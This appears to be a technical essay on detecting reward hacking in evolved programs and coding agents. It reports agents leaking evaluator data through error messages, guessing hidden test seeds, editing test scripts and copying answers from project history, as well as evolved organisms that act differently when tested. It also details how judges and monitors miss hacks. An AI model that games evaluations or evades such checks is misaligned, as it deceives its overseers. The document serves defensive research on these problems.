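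If the evaluator is deterministic, rerunning it on the same cases will return 90 every time, but the program may still have been lucky because those cases happen to suit it. Fresh cases will lower the score whether the program was lucky or had memorised the answers, so the analyser needs to know how large a drop to expect from luck alone.

### Setting the alarm

To find out whether the fresh cases are harder, the analyser can run both evaluators on ordinary candidates that somebody has examined and found free of reward hacking, such as the initial program and its early descendants. If the cases are harder, these candidates will lose points too. A winner that loses 8 points is not suspicious if these candidates typically lose between 3 and 9.

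With 99 honest candidates, a simple rule is to raise a warning only when a new candidate's drop is larger than all of theirs. If the new candidate is honest and comparable to the 99, the chance of a false alarm is about 1 in 100. Warning at anything above the fifth-largest drop would catch hacks that cause smaller drops but increase the chance of a false alarm to about 5 in 100. These rates apply to each test, so an analyser that checks 300 honest candidates under the stricter rule should expect about three false alarms.

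Search winners are not fully comparable to ordinary candidates, because selection favours lucky ones. With a noisy evaluator, the analyser can avoid this problem by measuring the drop from the average of the repeated runs (84 in the example) instead of from the original score. Otherwise, it can imitate the selection by repeatedly drawing a group of honest candidates, picking the one with the best search score and recording how far its score drops. Each group should be as large as the number of candidates the real winner had to beat, which may require more honest programs than the designer has. Undetected hacks among the programs assumed to be honest would also raise the threshold and make the alarm less sensitive.

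### Contest programs on private tests

Pelleriti and colleagues re-tested the programming-contest runs in their EvoTrace dataset. The tasks came from AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest site, and the search used only public tests. For 30 run-problem pairs, the researchers used AtCoder's private tests to evaluate the programs that had successively held the best public score. They used AtCoder's rating points to measure the change from the starting program to the final one.

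| Framework | Pairs scored | Private result improved | Private result got worse | Largest loss in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 45 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 489 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1,995 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1,610 |

In the remaining 12 pairs, the private result did not change. Pelleriti and colleagues count a run as overfitting if its public score rose while its private result fell. They state that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, although their counts give three. The difference may not matter much, because two of EvoX's three losses were only 1 and 3 points. Without those, only OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve would be above 30%. They do not say how much the result of a program that had not overfit would normally change between the two sets of tests, so such small losses could easily be due to chance.

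The large losses are harder to dismiss. On the problem ahc024, OpenEvolve's final program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. Each framework has only one result here, so the gap could come from chance differences between the two runs rather than from the frameworks. On ahc027, three of the four frameworks overfit, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that overfitting was easier to predict from the problem than from the framework.

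The re-scoring does not show why a program got worse. The program's constants may have suited the public cases, or it may have crashed or run out of time on some private ones. Somebody would have to read the code of the nine overfitting programs to find out whether any of them was a hack.

### Shared faults and recognisable tests

A re-test cannot expose a fault that the original evaluator and the new one share. In the CacheCraft searches, the evaluator never checked how many tokens a policy kept. A re-test on new prompts would have used the same code, so the policies that kept every token would probably have scored about as well again.

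A second measurement of the same quantity is less likely to share a fault with the first if it uses an unrelated method. Georgiev and colleagues posed a problem that asked for arrangements of thin triangles covering as little area as possible. Their evaluator used a geometry library, and they checked the areas by sampling points, either at random or on a dense grid. A bug in the library is unlikely to affect the point count in the same way. Sampling can find large errors but not tiny ones. If the triangles cover a tenth of the sampled region, a million random points give their area with a typical error of about 0.3%.

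A candidate may also behave differently during a test. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from Charles Ofria's work with Avida, a platform for experiments on evolution in which digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, compete to reproduce. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, without the added effect of mutations that make them reproduce faster. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent.

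Reproduction rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless in the test but reproduced quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but reproduction rates still rose, because organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction. An organism that performs a task with probability p has a 1 − p chance of not performing it in a single test. At p = ½, half of these organisms pass, and half of those that pass benefit in the normal environment.

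Repeating the test makes passing by chance less likely but does not rule it out. An organism that performs the task with probability p = ½ has only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten tests, while one with p = 1/11 still has a 39% chance. The second organism has a smaller advantage, however, because it performs the task less often.

Ofria's test determined which organisms survived, so evolution favoured any that could pass it while still reproducing quickly outside it. The same can happen in a program search if the analyser's re-tests determine which candidates become parents. Withholding some re-test results from selection until the run ends removes that pressure. Ofria eventually tracked reproduction rates along each lineage while the system ran, and removed any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

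## Checking code with fixed rules and language-model judges

Re-testing a program with a second evaluator cannot expose a fault that both evaluators share, but the program's code may still show how it got its score. Fixed rules check the code for particular operations or changes and always give the same result for the same program. A language-model judge can compare the code with the task and may detect a hack that nobody listed in advance. However, judges require more computation than rules, and few studies have measured how often they are wrong.

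### Parsing the program

An analyser can find forbidden operations by parsing the program into a syntax tree, where every import, function call and variable name has a known role, and comparing the names in the tree with a list. This is more reliable than a plain text search. For example, a search for "eval", the Python function that runs text as code, also finds the harmless name "evaluate" and any comment that mentions either.

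Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to search each program for seven names (sys, os, inspect, eval, exec, getattr and setattr) and to return no score if any of them appear. A program can use these to access the Python interpreter, the operating system and other running code, to run text as code, or to change objects indirectly.

A list of forbidden names misses any name left off it. Google Cloud's examples, for instance, don't include Python's built-in open function, which reads files without any import. Peng and colleagues use a stricter check in AgenticEvolve, which rejects any candidate that imports a module other than math or the numerical library NumPy, calls a function that handles files or runs code, or uses a name with double underscores. Python programs normally need double-underscore names to define comparison or length for their own objects. Banning them would therefore reject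 the special objects in the sorting example, and probably also the AlphaEvolve list with its own definition of length.

Strict rules also reject legitimate programs. Most Python classes use a double-underscore name to set up new objects, so this check rejects them. It would also have rejected the EvoTrace program that imported JAX and Optax. These rejections matter less in the searches Peng and colleagues introduced the check for, because the candidates are mostly short formulas.

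Google Cloud suggests comparing either the text or the syntax trees to check that the code outside the permitted block is unchanged. A text comparison raises a warning for an extra space, while a tree comparison ignores spacing and comments. But protected code can be unchanged and still have no effect, because in Python a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name. A candidate could redefine a protected function inside the permitted block, so the analyser should reject any block that redefines a protected name.

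These checks usually take a fraction of a second, so the analyser can check every candidate before the evaluator runs it. Because the checks are repeatable, a designer can apply a new rule to the whole archive and see which candidates it would have rejected.

### A leak through error messages

Peng and colleagues added their check after some candidates obtained data they were not supposed to have. One task was to find a formula for the growth of a biological population, which included a wave of unknown frequency. In this configuration, the agents could submit programs for scoring but could not analyse the data themselves. One candidate crashed, and the error message revealed the evaluator's location on the computer. Later candidates on the same island searched the task's folder, loaded the training data, analysed it and returned the results in error messages. The frequency they found then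 spread to the other two islands through migration.

The researchers discarded the original runs in this configuration and repeated them with the code check and much shorter error messages. In the new runs, 14 of 3,988 submissions still contained attempts to obtain values from the evaluation. Thirteen of them used print statements or error messages, which the code check allows. These attempts failed because the evaluator no longer returned that output and gave the programs symbols instead of data. The code check alone would not have been enough.

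Peng and colleagues searched the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning for signs of such attempts, such as file access. They read every match by hand, together with the model's next step. They also found agents trying to reconstruct hidden test cases, for instance by guessing the random seed. One agent claimed to have succeeded, but only 1.1% of its values matched the hidden ones. Random guesses would match about 1.2% of the time, because the hidden values were whole numbers from 20 to 100. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot rule out attempts that left no trace in the records.

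### Hacks written in ordinary code

Many hacks use no forbidden operation. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that CacheCraft's evaluator first checked each program's syntax and imports. Policies that kept every token passed this check because they had only left out the step that drops tokens, in code they were allowed to change. In the sorting example, the program that returns five zeros and the one with a table of answers would also pass.

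Whether code that returns fixed values is a hack depends on the task. Returning five zeros is wrong for a sorting program but right for one that sets up an empty scoreboard. A rule against long tables of constants could also flag the many numerical programs that contain legitimate tables of coefficients.

### What a judge reads and answers

A judge can take the task into account if its prompt includes the problem statement. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave its judges the statement and the final program. The prompt described common hacks, such as reading the test file or hardcoding answers, and asked whether the program used any of them. Each judge had to return a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the code that supported its answer.

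The prompt also had a separate category for heuristics, which are shortcuts that handle many cases without solving the whole problem. Without that category, each judge would have to set its own boundary between overfitting and hacking.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tests kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, that language models have written to run faster than a standard version. Each language-model judge receives the standard version, the new code and the measured savings in time or memory, then picks one of five labels, including "uncertain".

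A judge can miss a hack because it lacks the relevant evidence. GPT-5 missed two hacks in EvilGenie, both on a problem with an incorrect test case. Gabor and colleagues point out that the judge was not given the tests, so it may have classified an attempt to match the wrong answer as an honest mistake. For an evolved candidate, an analyser could give the judge the output contract, the test cases, the parent's code and both scores.

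*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) examined the reasoning behind judges' correct and incorrect verdicts. Successful judges usually quoted specific lines and worked out their consequences. Others wrongly cleared a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result, or because the agent had openly described what it was doing. Comments in an evolved program could mislead a judge in a similar way, so an analyser can remove them before the judge sees the code, as in one account of ACES.

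### Vesper's flag rates

Ishibashi and colleagues built a judge into Vesper, their search system in which coding agents write the candidate programs. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Vesper does not use programs flagged as exploits as parents.

The researchers tested Vesper on the 26-circle packing problem, with 40 million tokens per run and two runs per condition. One of two OpenAI programming models, gpt-5.2-codex or the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini, generated the candidates, and gpt-5.1-codex-mini was always the judge. In some runs, the agents could also query a database of earlier attempts. The program counts and flag rates below are averages over the two runs, and the score is from the better run.

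| Model writing candidates | Judge | Database | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | On | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | On | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Off | Yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Off | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
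| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues' scores do not support their conclusion that the judge improved the stronger model's results. Without the database, the best valid score was 2.63599 whether the judge was on or off, and with the database it was lower when the judge was on. Judging also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

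In the runs without a judge, the hacks with scores above 10^10 apparently stayed in the population, yet those searches still reached 2.63599. This is surprising because the paper warns that a single hack with an inflated score can make the rest of a search effectively meaningless. For this task, checking the circles' positions directly would have caught any invalid packing more reliably than a judge.

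The paper also concludes that more capable models produce more hacks. The flag rates are weak evidence for this, because the results include no human check of the judge's verdicts. The smaller model was also judging its own output, so a rate of 0% could mean that it wrote no hacks or that it failed to recognise them.

The runs without a judge provide some independent evidence. In those runs, the stronger model's programs got impossible scores both with and without the database. The smaller model's best raw score was 2.63598, so it produced no hacks with absurd scores, though it may have produced less obvious ones. The smaller model produced fewer programs, but this does not explain the difference in flag rates. If 7.8% of its programs had been flagged, its two runs without the database would have had about 16 flags.

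Two models on one task are not enough to show that more capable models hack more often. Gabor and colleagues found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less often.

The stronger model's flag rate was about twice as high with the database as without it. The difference could be due to chance, because a run that finds one trick early may produce many versions of it. The paper reports 29 flags among 352 programs (8.2%) in its text but 26 among 338 (7.8%) in its table.

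### EvilGenie's comparison with human review

EvilGenie compares its judges with human reviewers, although its programs do not come from an evolutionary search. It consists of 154 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. Each agent works in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and a script that runs them, and it can edit all of these. The researchers hold back 30% of the test cases, up to ten.

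They ran three commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, on every problem. They looked for hacks with language-model judges, the held-out tests and a check for edited or deleted test files. The held-out tests flag a program that passes all the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test. People then reviewed the flagged cases. The counts below come from the paper's percentages and error tables.

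| Method | Programs checked | Hacks caught | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 308 (Codex and Claude Code) | 9 of 11 | 3 |
| Held-out tests | 462 | 7 of 14 | 7 |
| File-edit check | 462 | 1 of 14 | 5 |

Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5 had a false-positive rate of 1% and missed 2 of 12 hacks (16.7%). Their other figures add up to 11 hacks, which would make the miss rate 18%.

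The held-out tests missed half the hacks. Four of the missed programs passed both the visible and held-out tests, and three failed the visible ones, for example because they hardcoded only some of the answers. Those three would matter less in an evolutionary search, which rarely breeds from programs that fail its tests. The held-out tests also flagged seven other programs, of which three were heuristics and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

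The file-edit check caught a hack that a judge reading only the problem and the solution could not have noticed. Gemini had removed the time limit from the test script, although its submitted solution was correct. In the other five cases the check flagged, Gemini had deleted the script after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up.

Gabor and colleagues describe language-model judges as highly effective in unambiguous cases. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or contained errors. On the other 145, GPT-5 caught every hack and raised one false alarm, but the published percentages imply that Codex and Claude Code produced only four hacks there. A judge that misses half of all hacks would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

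On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 caught five of seven hacks and raised two false alarms. Most of these mistakes were debatable. For example, some programs calculated the right answer and then hardcoded the number of decimal places the tests expected.

Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the programs that no method had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. The reported miss rates therefore leave out any hack that every method overlooked.

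### Other error rates

Gabor and colleagues also quote a study of GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found 18 hacks in 789 samples of more complex work. Its judge also missed 16.7% of hacks but flagged 4.6% of samples without hacks. If both rates apply to all 789 samples, the judge caught 15 hacks and wrongly flagged about 35 other samples, so only about 30% of its flags were correct. When hacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than real detections.

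Deshpande and colleagues built TRACE, a benchmark of 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 268 of which contain hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts, and software engineers checked them. When the judges assessed one transcript at a time, the best model tested, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45%. As a judge, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

Deshpande and colleagues define the detection rate as a macro F1 score, so GPT-5.2's 45% is not the share of hacks it caught. An F1 score combines precision and recall, and the macro version averages the score for hacks with the score for honest transcripts. If they calculated it in the usual way over the whole benchmark, tossing a coin would score about 50%. GPT-5.2 reached 63% when it judged several transcripts together, which the next section covers.

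The models were better at identifying mechanical hacks, such as changes to tests, than hacks that required understanding the context. TRACE may be harder than judging evolved programs because its hacks are deliberately subtle and its transcripts average 26 messages, while an evolved candidate is often a single short file.

KernelBench-Verified shows that language-model judges can catch hacks that other tests miss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed 453 kernels that had passed hidden correctness tests and were faster than the standard version. The audit confirmed six hacks, or 1.3%. There may have been more, because both judges could have missed the same hack.

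### Voting

Judges sometimes give different answers about the same program, so an analyser can ask several times and take a vote. HackDetector does this for GSO, a benchmark in which language models try to speed up real software. When a model's change passes the tests, HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's solution, the model's change and a list of criteria. It collects several independent verdicts, takes the majority, and uses the majority's share of the votes as its confidence. Its developers refined the criteria by checking hundreds of flagged hacks by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not how many hacks the judge missed.

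Voting works well when a judge's mistakes are independent. If a judge has an 80% chance of catching a hack each time, the majority of five verdicts will catch it 94% of the time. But if a judge always detects four kinds of hack and never detects a fifth, extra votes change nothing. If a judge has only a 30% chance of catching a hack each time, voting lowers the detection rate to 16%.

Measurements from TRACE suggest that language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Repeated runs of one model gave the same verdict about 90% of the time, and the three best models agreed with each other 90.9% of the time. If different models made independent mistakes, each would have to be right about 95% of the time to agree that often, but their detection rates were much lower.

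*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found a similar problem. Its two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers compared the judges with human labels on a small set of cases, most chosen for their difficulty. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but the human reviewer disagreed with them on five of the 23. The researchers do not treat this as an estimate of the judges' overall accuracy, but it does show that two judges can agree and both be wrong.

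When several different models judge a program, flagging it if any of them objects catches more hacks but raises more false alarms than requiring them all to agree. In its most thorough procedure, EvilGenie sent a program to human review if any of five judges or either of the other methods flagged it.

### Before or after the program runs

Vesper and HackDetector judge programs after the evaluator has run them. *Frontis-MA1* describes a judge that reads the code before it runs. The researchers were using reinforcement learning to train a model to write machine-learning programs. On difficult tasks, training stalled at the low plateau described earlier, where the model submitted shuffled copies of the sample answer file.

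One system added OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge. If the judge flags a program, the program never runs and receives a reward of −0.5. Task scores are converted to rewards between 0 and 1, so a flagged program receives a lower reward than a legitimate one with a very poor score.

Judging programs before running them saves computing time, which matters when a single program can take minutes or hours to run. It can also prevent damage like that done by the GenProg candidate, which deleted the answer files. But the judge can't see the program's output, running time or score, and it has to read every candidate, while a judge used afterwards can concentrate on the high scorers. If the judge wrongly flags a legitimate program, the program never runs, so the researchers get no score that might have revealed the mistake. The paper gives no error rate for o3-mini.

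### From single programs to populations

EvilGenie and HackDetector deal with coding agents, and the Frontis-MA1 judge deals with a model in training. Their prompts and procedures can be reused for evolved programs, which also come with a stated task and often fit in one file. Their error rates transfer less well because they depend on the kinds of hack in the sample, and precision also depends on how common hacks are.

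A missed hack is only one wrong label in a benchmark, but it does more harm in an evolutionary search because it can become a parent. If a judge catches 83% of hacks, the rate EvilGenie reports for GPT-5, and a search produces 20 unrelated hacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83^20, or about 98%. The judge may then miss that hack's descendants too, because they use the same trick.

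As with re-tests, using the judge's verdicts to choose parents favours programs that the judge wrongly clears. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked once they trained a model against it.

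## Comparing behaviour across the population

A judge that reads one program at a time can miss a hack that looks like routine work. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, a command that a coding agent had used to list a software project's past changes. The list included the official fix for the bug the agent was supposed to repair. The judge called the command "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers described the exploit.

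An evolutionary search produces hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same task, which can be compared for evidence that a single program can't provide. If the highest scorers all do something that other candidates rarely do, that behaviour may explain their scores. An analyser can find the behaviour without knowing in advance what a hack would look like, but someone still has to decide whether it is one.

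### Recording and grouping behaviour

The analyser first runs every candidate on the same inputs and records what each one does. The record can include outputs, running time, memory use, files opened, library functions called, and errors raised or caught. If coding agents write the candidates, the record should also include the agents' commands.

The next step is to turn the record into features that the analyser can compare. Some are numbers, such as running time, and others are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the program opened a file. Numerical features need a common scale, since memory in bytes would otherwise outweigh time in seconds. The analyser should leave out the score and anything that follows directly from it, such as the number of tests passed, because high scorers differ from the rest on those by definition.

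Written summaries can capture behaviour that nobody thought to list as a feature. In Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, a language model describes each action of a coding agent in two lines of about ten words, one saying what the agent did and the other the likely reason. The prompt forbids naming files, libraries or functions, so that two agents doing the same thing in different projects get nearly the same summary. A second model converts each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and similar summaries get similar lists.

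The analyser then groups similar candidates. For programs with definite outputs, it can group those that give identical outputs on every input, which would put all the sorting programs that return five zeros together. Otherwise, it can run a standard clustering algorithm on the features or summaries. Finally, it looks for groups that contain many high scorers and behave differently from the rest of the population.

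### A feature that is 22 times as common at the top

Suppose some programs in a population of 1,000 suppress a certain error, so they keep running when a calculation fails. This feature appears in 18 of the 20 top-scoring programs (90%) and 40 of the other 980 (4.1%), so it is about 22 times as common at the top. If the feature had no connection with the score, and the programs were independent, we would expect only about one of the top 20 to have it.

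However, the ratio is a poor way to rank features. A feature that appears in only one top candidate and one other candidate has a ratio of 49, more than twice that of the suppressed error, even though only two programs contain it. Subtracting the shares avoids this problem. The difference is 86 percentage points for the suppressed error and about 5 for the rare feature.

Checking many features also produces coincidences. If 1,000 features each occur in 58 of the 1,000 candidates and none affects the score, about five of them will turn up in at least five of the top 20 candidates, where they will look more than four times as common as in the whole population. The analyser can measure how large these coincidences get by shuffling the scores among the candidates, repeating the whole comparison, and recording the largest difference.

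Even a strong association does not show what the feature does. For example, if the evaluator averages scores only over the cases that finish, code that suppresses errors could raise a program's average by skipping the hard cases. But the same code might let a good program recover from a harmless failure.

### Counting by lineage

The 18 top candidates may also be much weaker evidence than they appear. If they all descend from one ancestor that suppressed the error, they are closer to one observation than to 18. They also inherited the rest of that ancestor's code, and the ancestor may have scored well because of a better algorithm, with the error handling passed on by accident.

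Biologists have the same problem when they look for the genes behind a trait in bacteria. In *Benchmarking bacterial genome-wide association study methods using simulated genomes and phenotypes*, Saber and Shapiro (2020) explain that bacteria reproduce by copying themselves, which makes it hard to separate the mutations that cause a trait from those inherited along with them. *Comprehensive Identification of Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms Associated with Beta-lactam Resistance* reports how much this can inflate test results. The inflation factor, which measures how far results exceed what chance would produce and should be about 1, was 80.16 in one set of bacteria. It fell to 2.56 when the researchers accounted for which bacteria belonged to the same cluster of relatives. In a second set it fell from 13.18 to 3.76, so some inflation remained in both sets.

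Brynildsrud, Bohlin and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid scoring of genes in microbial pan-genome-wide association studies with Scoary*, describe a way to count independent evidence for an association between a gene and a trait. Their program, Scoary, looks for pairs of bacteria in which one has both the gene and the trait and the other has neither. It then finds the largest number of pairs whose connecting paths on the family tree do not overlap. Pairs in which one bacterium has only the gene and the other has only the trait count against the association. If the gene is unrelated to the trait, both kinds of pair should be about equally common.

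Two family trees illustrate the method. Both have exactly the same numbers of bacteria with and without the gene and the trait, so a test that ignores ancestry gives a p-value of 0.0000028 for each. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no association.) In the first tree, a single change near the root could explain the whole pattern, and Scoary finds only one pair. In the second, it finds ten pairs, all with the association in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.002.

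Such counting is easier in evolutionary searches than in biology. *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution* (2025) notes that biologists usually have to infer the family tree, whereas digital evolution platforms typically record it as they run. The analyser can find every edit that introduced the feature to a child whose parent lacked it, and check whether the score rose. It then compares the share of these edits that raised the score with the share among all edits.

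Suppose nine edits introduced the suppressed error, and 20% of all edits in the run raise the score. Two histories could lie behind the same 58 candidates:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that introduced the feature | 9 | 9 |
| Edits among these that raised the score | 1 | 8 |
| Number expected if the feature is irrelevant | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Edits from which the 18 top candidates descend | 1 | 8 |

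The first history is no evidence that the feature raises scores. In the second, the probability of eight or more successes by chance is about 1 in 50,000. The count has to include edits whose descendants scored badly, and looking only at the winners' ancestors would miss them. Edits that removed the feature can provide further evidence that it matters, for example if three descendants lost it and their scores fell.

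Separate edits are not always independent. A language model may have copied the feature from another program in its prompt, so an edit is a new origin only if none of the programs shown to the model had the feature. Pelleriti and colleagues found that lines deleted from a lineage often come back later. Counting every return as a new origin would exaggerate the evidence. Origins in separate runs, or on separate islands before the first migration, are safer to count as independent.

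Counting by lineage misses many real effects. Brynildsrud and colleagues tested Scoary on a gene known to cause resistance to the antibiotic erythromycin in pneumococcus bacteria. They drew ten random samples at each of several sizes. With 50 bacteria per sample, the test that ignored ancestry detected the gene in all ten samples, and adding the correction for ancestry reduced this to none. With 110 bacteria, the corrected test detected it in eight. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, all showing an effect in the same direction.

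Few hacks will pass such a test, because a hack often arises once and then spreads by descent. A single origin is therefore no reason to dismiss a suspicious feature, but it does mean that the contrast has identified only a lineage, not which part of its code raised the score. The analyser can find that part by undoing the changes one at a time, as described earlier, an experiment that biologists studying old samples cannot run.

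### Why a breakthrough looks the same

Genuine improvements spread by descent just as hacks do, so the lineage count can give the same result for both. For example, a faster algorithm that arises in one program may soon appear in 18 of the top 20 programs and almost none of the others.

Unusual behaviour does not separate reward hacks from legitimate solutions either. Dharna and colleagues describe Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. According to David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move was brilliant and helped AlphaGo win the game. An analyser that removed every high scorer with strange behaviour would have removed it.

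Comparing the winners with the rest of the population is most useful for choosing what to inspect. A reviewer who knows that the winners share an unusual piece of error handling can check whether it helps with the intended goal, for example by testing the programs on the cases they skip. This takes far less time than reading 1,000 programs.

### Hodoscope's comparison of coding agents

Zhong and colleagues measured how much reviewing such a comparison saves, although they worked with the actions of coding agents and not with evolved programs. Hodoscope places the summaries on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group of agents occupies each part of it. With K groups, the value for group g at point p is

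Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of f at p for the other groups) / (K − 1),

where f is the estimated density. A positive value marks behaviour that is more common in group g than in the others on average. Hodoscope then suggests an order of review. It favours actions with high values that are also far from those already on the list, so the reviewer does not see twenty versions of the same command.

The researchers found a new fault this way in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from software libraries. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of commands that read the project's history. The history still contained the original code, and the agent had copied it. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

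Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a benchmark of 16 tasks. These four models therefore probably solved two fewer tasks each. A change that small could be partly chance, and the researchers do not give new scores for models that had not used the history. The evidence for MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger because its score fell further and reviewers saw it copying the code.

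The other two tests involved known hacks. ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, and the researchers compared GPT-5's behaviour on these tasks and on the original, solvable versions. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, they compared iQuest-Coder, which had access to future fixes in the project history, with four other models. The table gives the average number of actions a reviewer would inspect, up to and including the first confirmed hack.

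| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were confirmed hacks | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Full Hodoscope procedure | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without written summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the reviewer's work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reviewing in random order. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, reviewing the group's most common behaviour first worked almost as well. These figures also apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. A reviewer who did not know which of the 15 models on Commit0 had cheated would have to look at several maps.

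Summarising 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents each, so one summary for each of 1,000 evolved programs would cost about $3 if the records were of similar length. Older and weaker models worked about as well, placing the first hack second to fourth on average.

Hacks found this way can also be given to a judge as examples, but this does not always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to a judge's prompt and measured the probability that it would rank a random hack above a random honest transcript. The probability rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini, a much better judge. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of hacks that GPT-5.4-mini caught fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those patterns. A designer should therefore test a judge on known cases before and after adding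 examples.

### Showing a judge several candidates at once

A language model judge can also compare transcripts directly. In the TRACE experiments, Deshpande and colleagues gave language models one, five or ten transcripts at a time and asked them to find the outliers that showed reward hacking. They also tested groups in which 25%, 50% or 90% of the transcripts were honest.

Judging transcripts in groups rather than one at a time raised GPT-5.2's detection score by 18 points, to 63%. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 points with groups of ten. The models also got better at identifying the type of hack. Most of that improvement came from going from one transcript to five, and going to ten added little.

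Some of the gain may come from the prompt. The published version includes an instruction to compare multiple transcripts and find outliers. If judges of single transcripts received the same instruction, they had nothing to compare, which could have lowered their scores. The prompt also implies that each group contains at least one hack, which could make a cautious judge such as Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to flag something.

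Each TRACE transcript has its own coding scenario, so the judges compared work on different tasks. Candidates in an evolutionary search all attempt the same task, so the differences between them should be easier to interpret. An analyser could show the judge a suspicious program with its parent and three ordinary programs from other lineages. The judge could then see what changed from the parent and how programs usually handle the same step. This is an inference from the TRACE results, since Deshpande and colleagues did not test evolved populations.

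### One code fragment in many cells

Each cell of a MAP-Elites archive holds a different kind of candidate, so good designs for different cells should differ to some extent. A code fragment that appears in the winners of many unrelated cells deserves inspection.

A hack may spread across different kinds of candidates because it often works in any of them. A walking controller for a tall robot usually needs changes before it suits a short one, whereas code that corrupts the distance measurement would help both equally. But useful general code also spreads. For example, a faster way to multiply matrices might improve every robot's controller.

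An analyser should first exclude fragments from the initial program, which may be everywhere because every candidate inherited them. It can then count how many separate edits introduced each remaining fragment, because the descendants of one candidate can occupy many cells. Bacterial studies treat repeated, independent appearances of a gene variant alongside a trait as a useful signal, according to *Hogwash*. In an archive, such appearances would suggest that the fragment itself raises scores, but they would not show that it does so without exploiting a flaw in the fitness function.

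Removing the fragment from the winners of about ten dissimilar cells and rescoring them gives more information. If their scores were nearly equal with the fragment and are far apart without it, the fragment may be hiding real differences in quality. In CacheCraft, the two policies that kept every token had equal scores until the researchers restored the missing cut, after which the scores were far apart. That was not a test of this method, however, and the case for checking archives this way rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

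### When nearly every candidate has the hack

All these comparisons need some candidates without the hack. Suppose the error-suppressing code spreads until it is in all of the top 20 candidates and 931 (95%) of the other 980. The code is then only 1.05 times as common at the top, so it looks like a normal part of the program. A population can reach this point in about a dozen generations, as the earlier takeover calculation showed.

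Both 2026 studies point to this weakness. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Hodoscope loses its advantage when a misbehaviour is equally common in every group. In TRACE, the judges got worse at identifying the type of hack as the share of honest transcripts fell from 90% to 25%.

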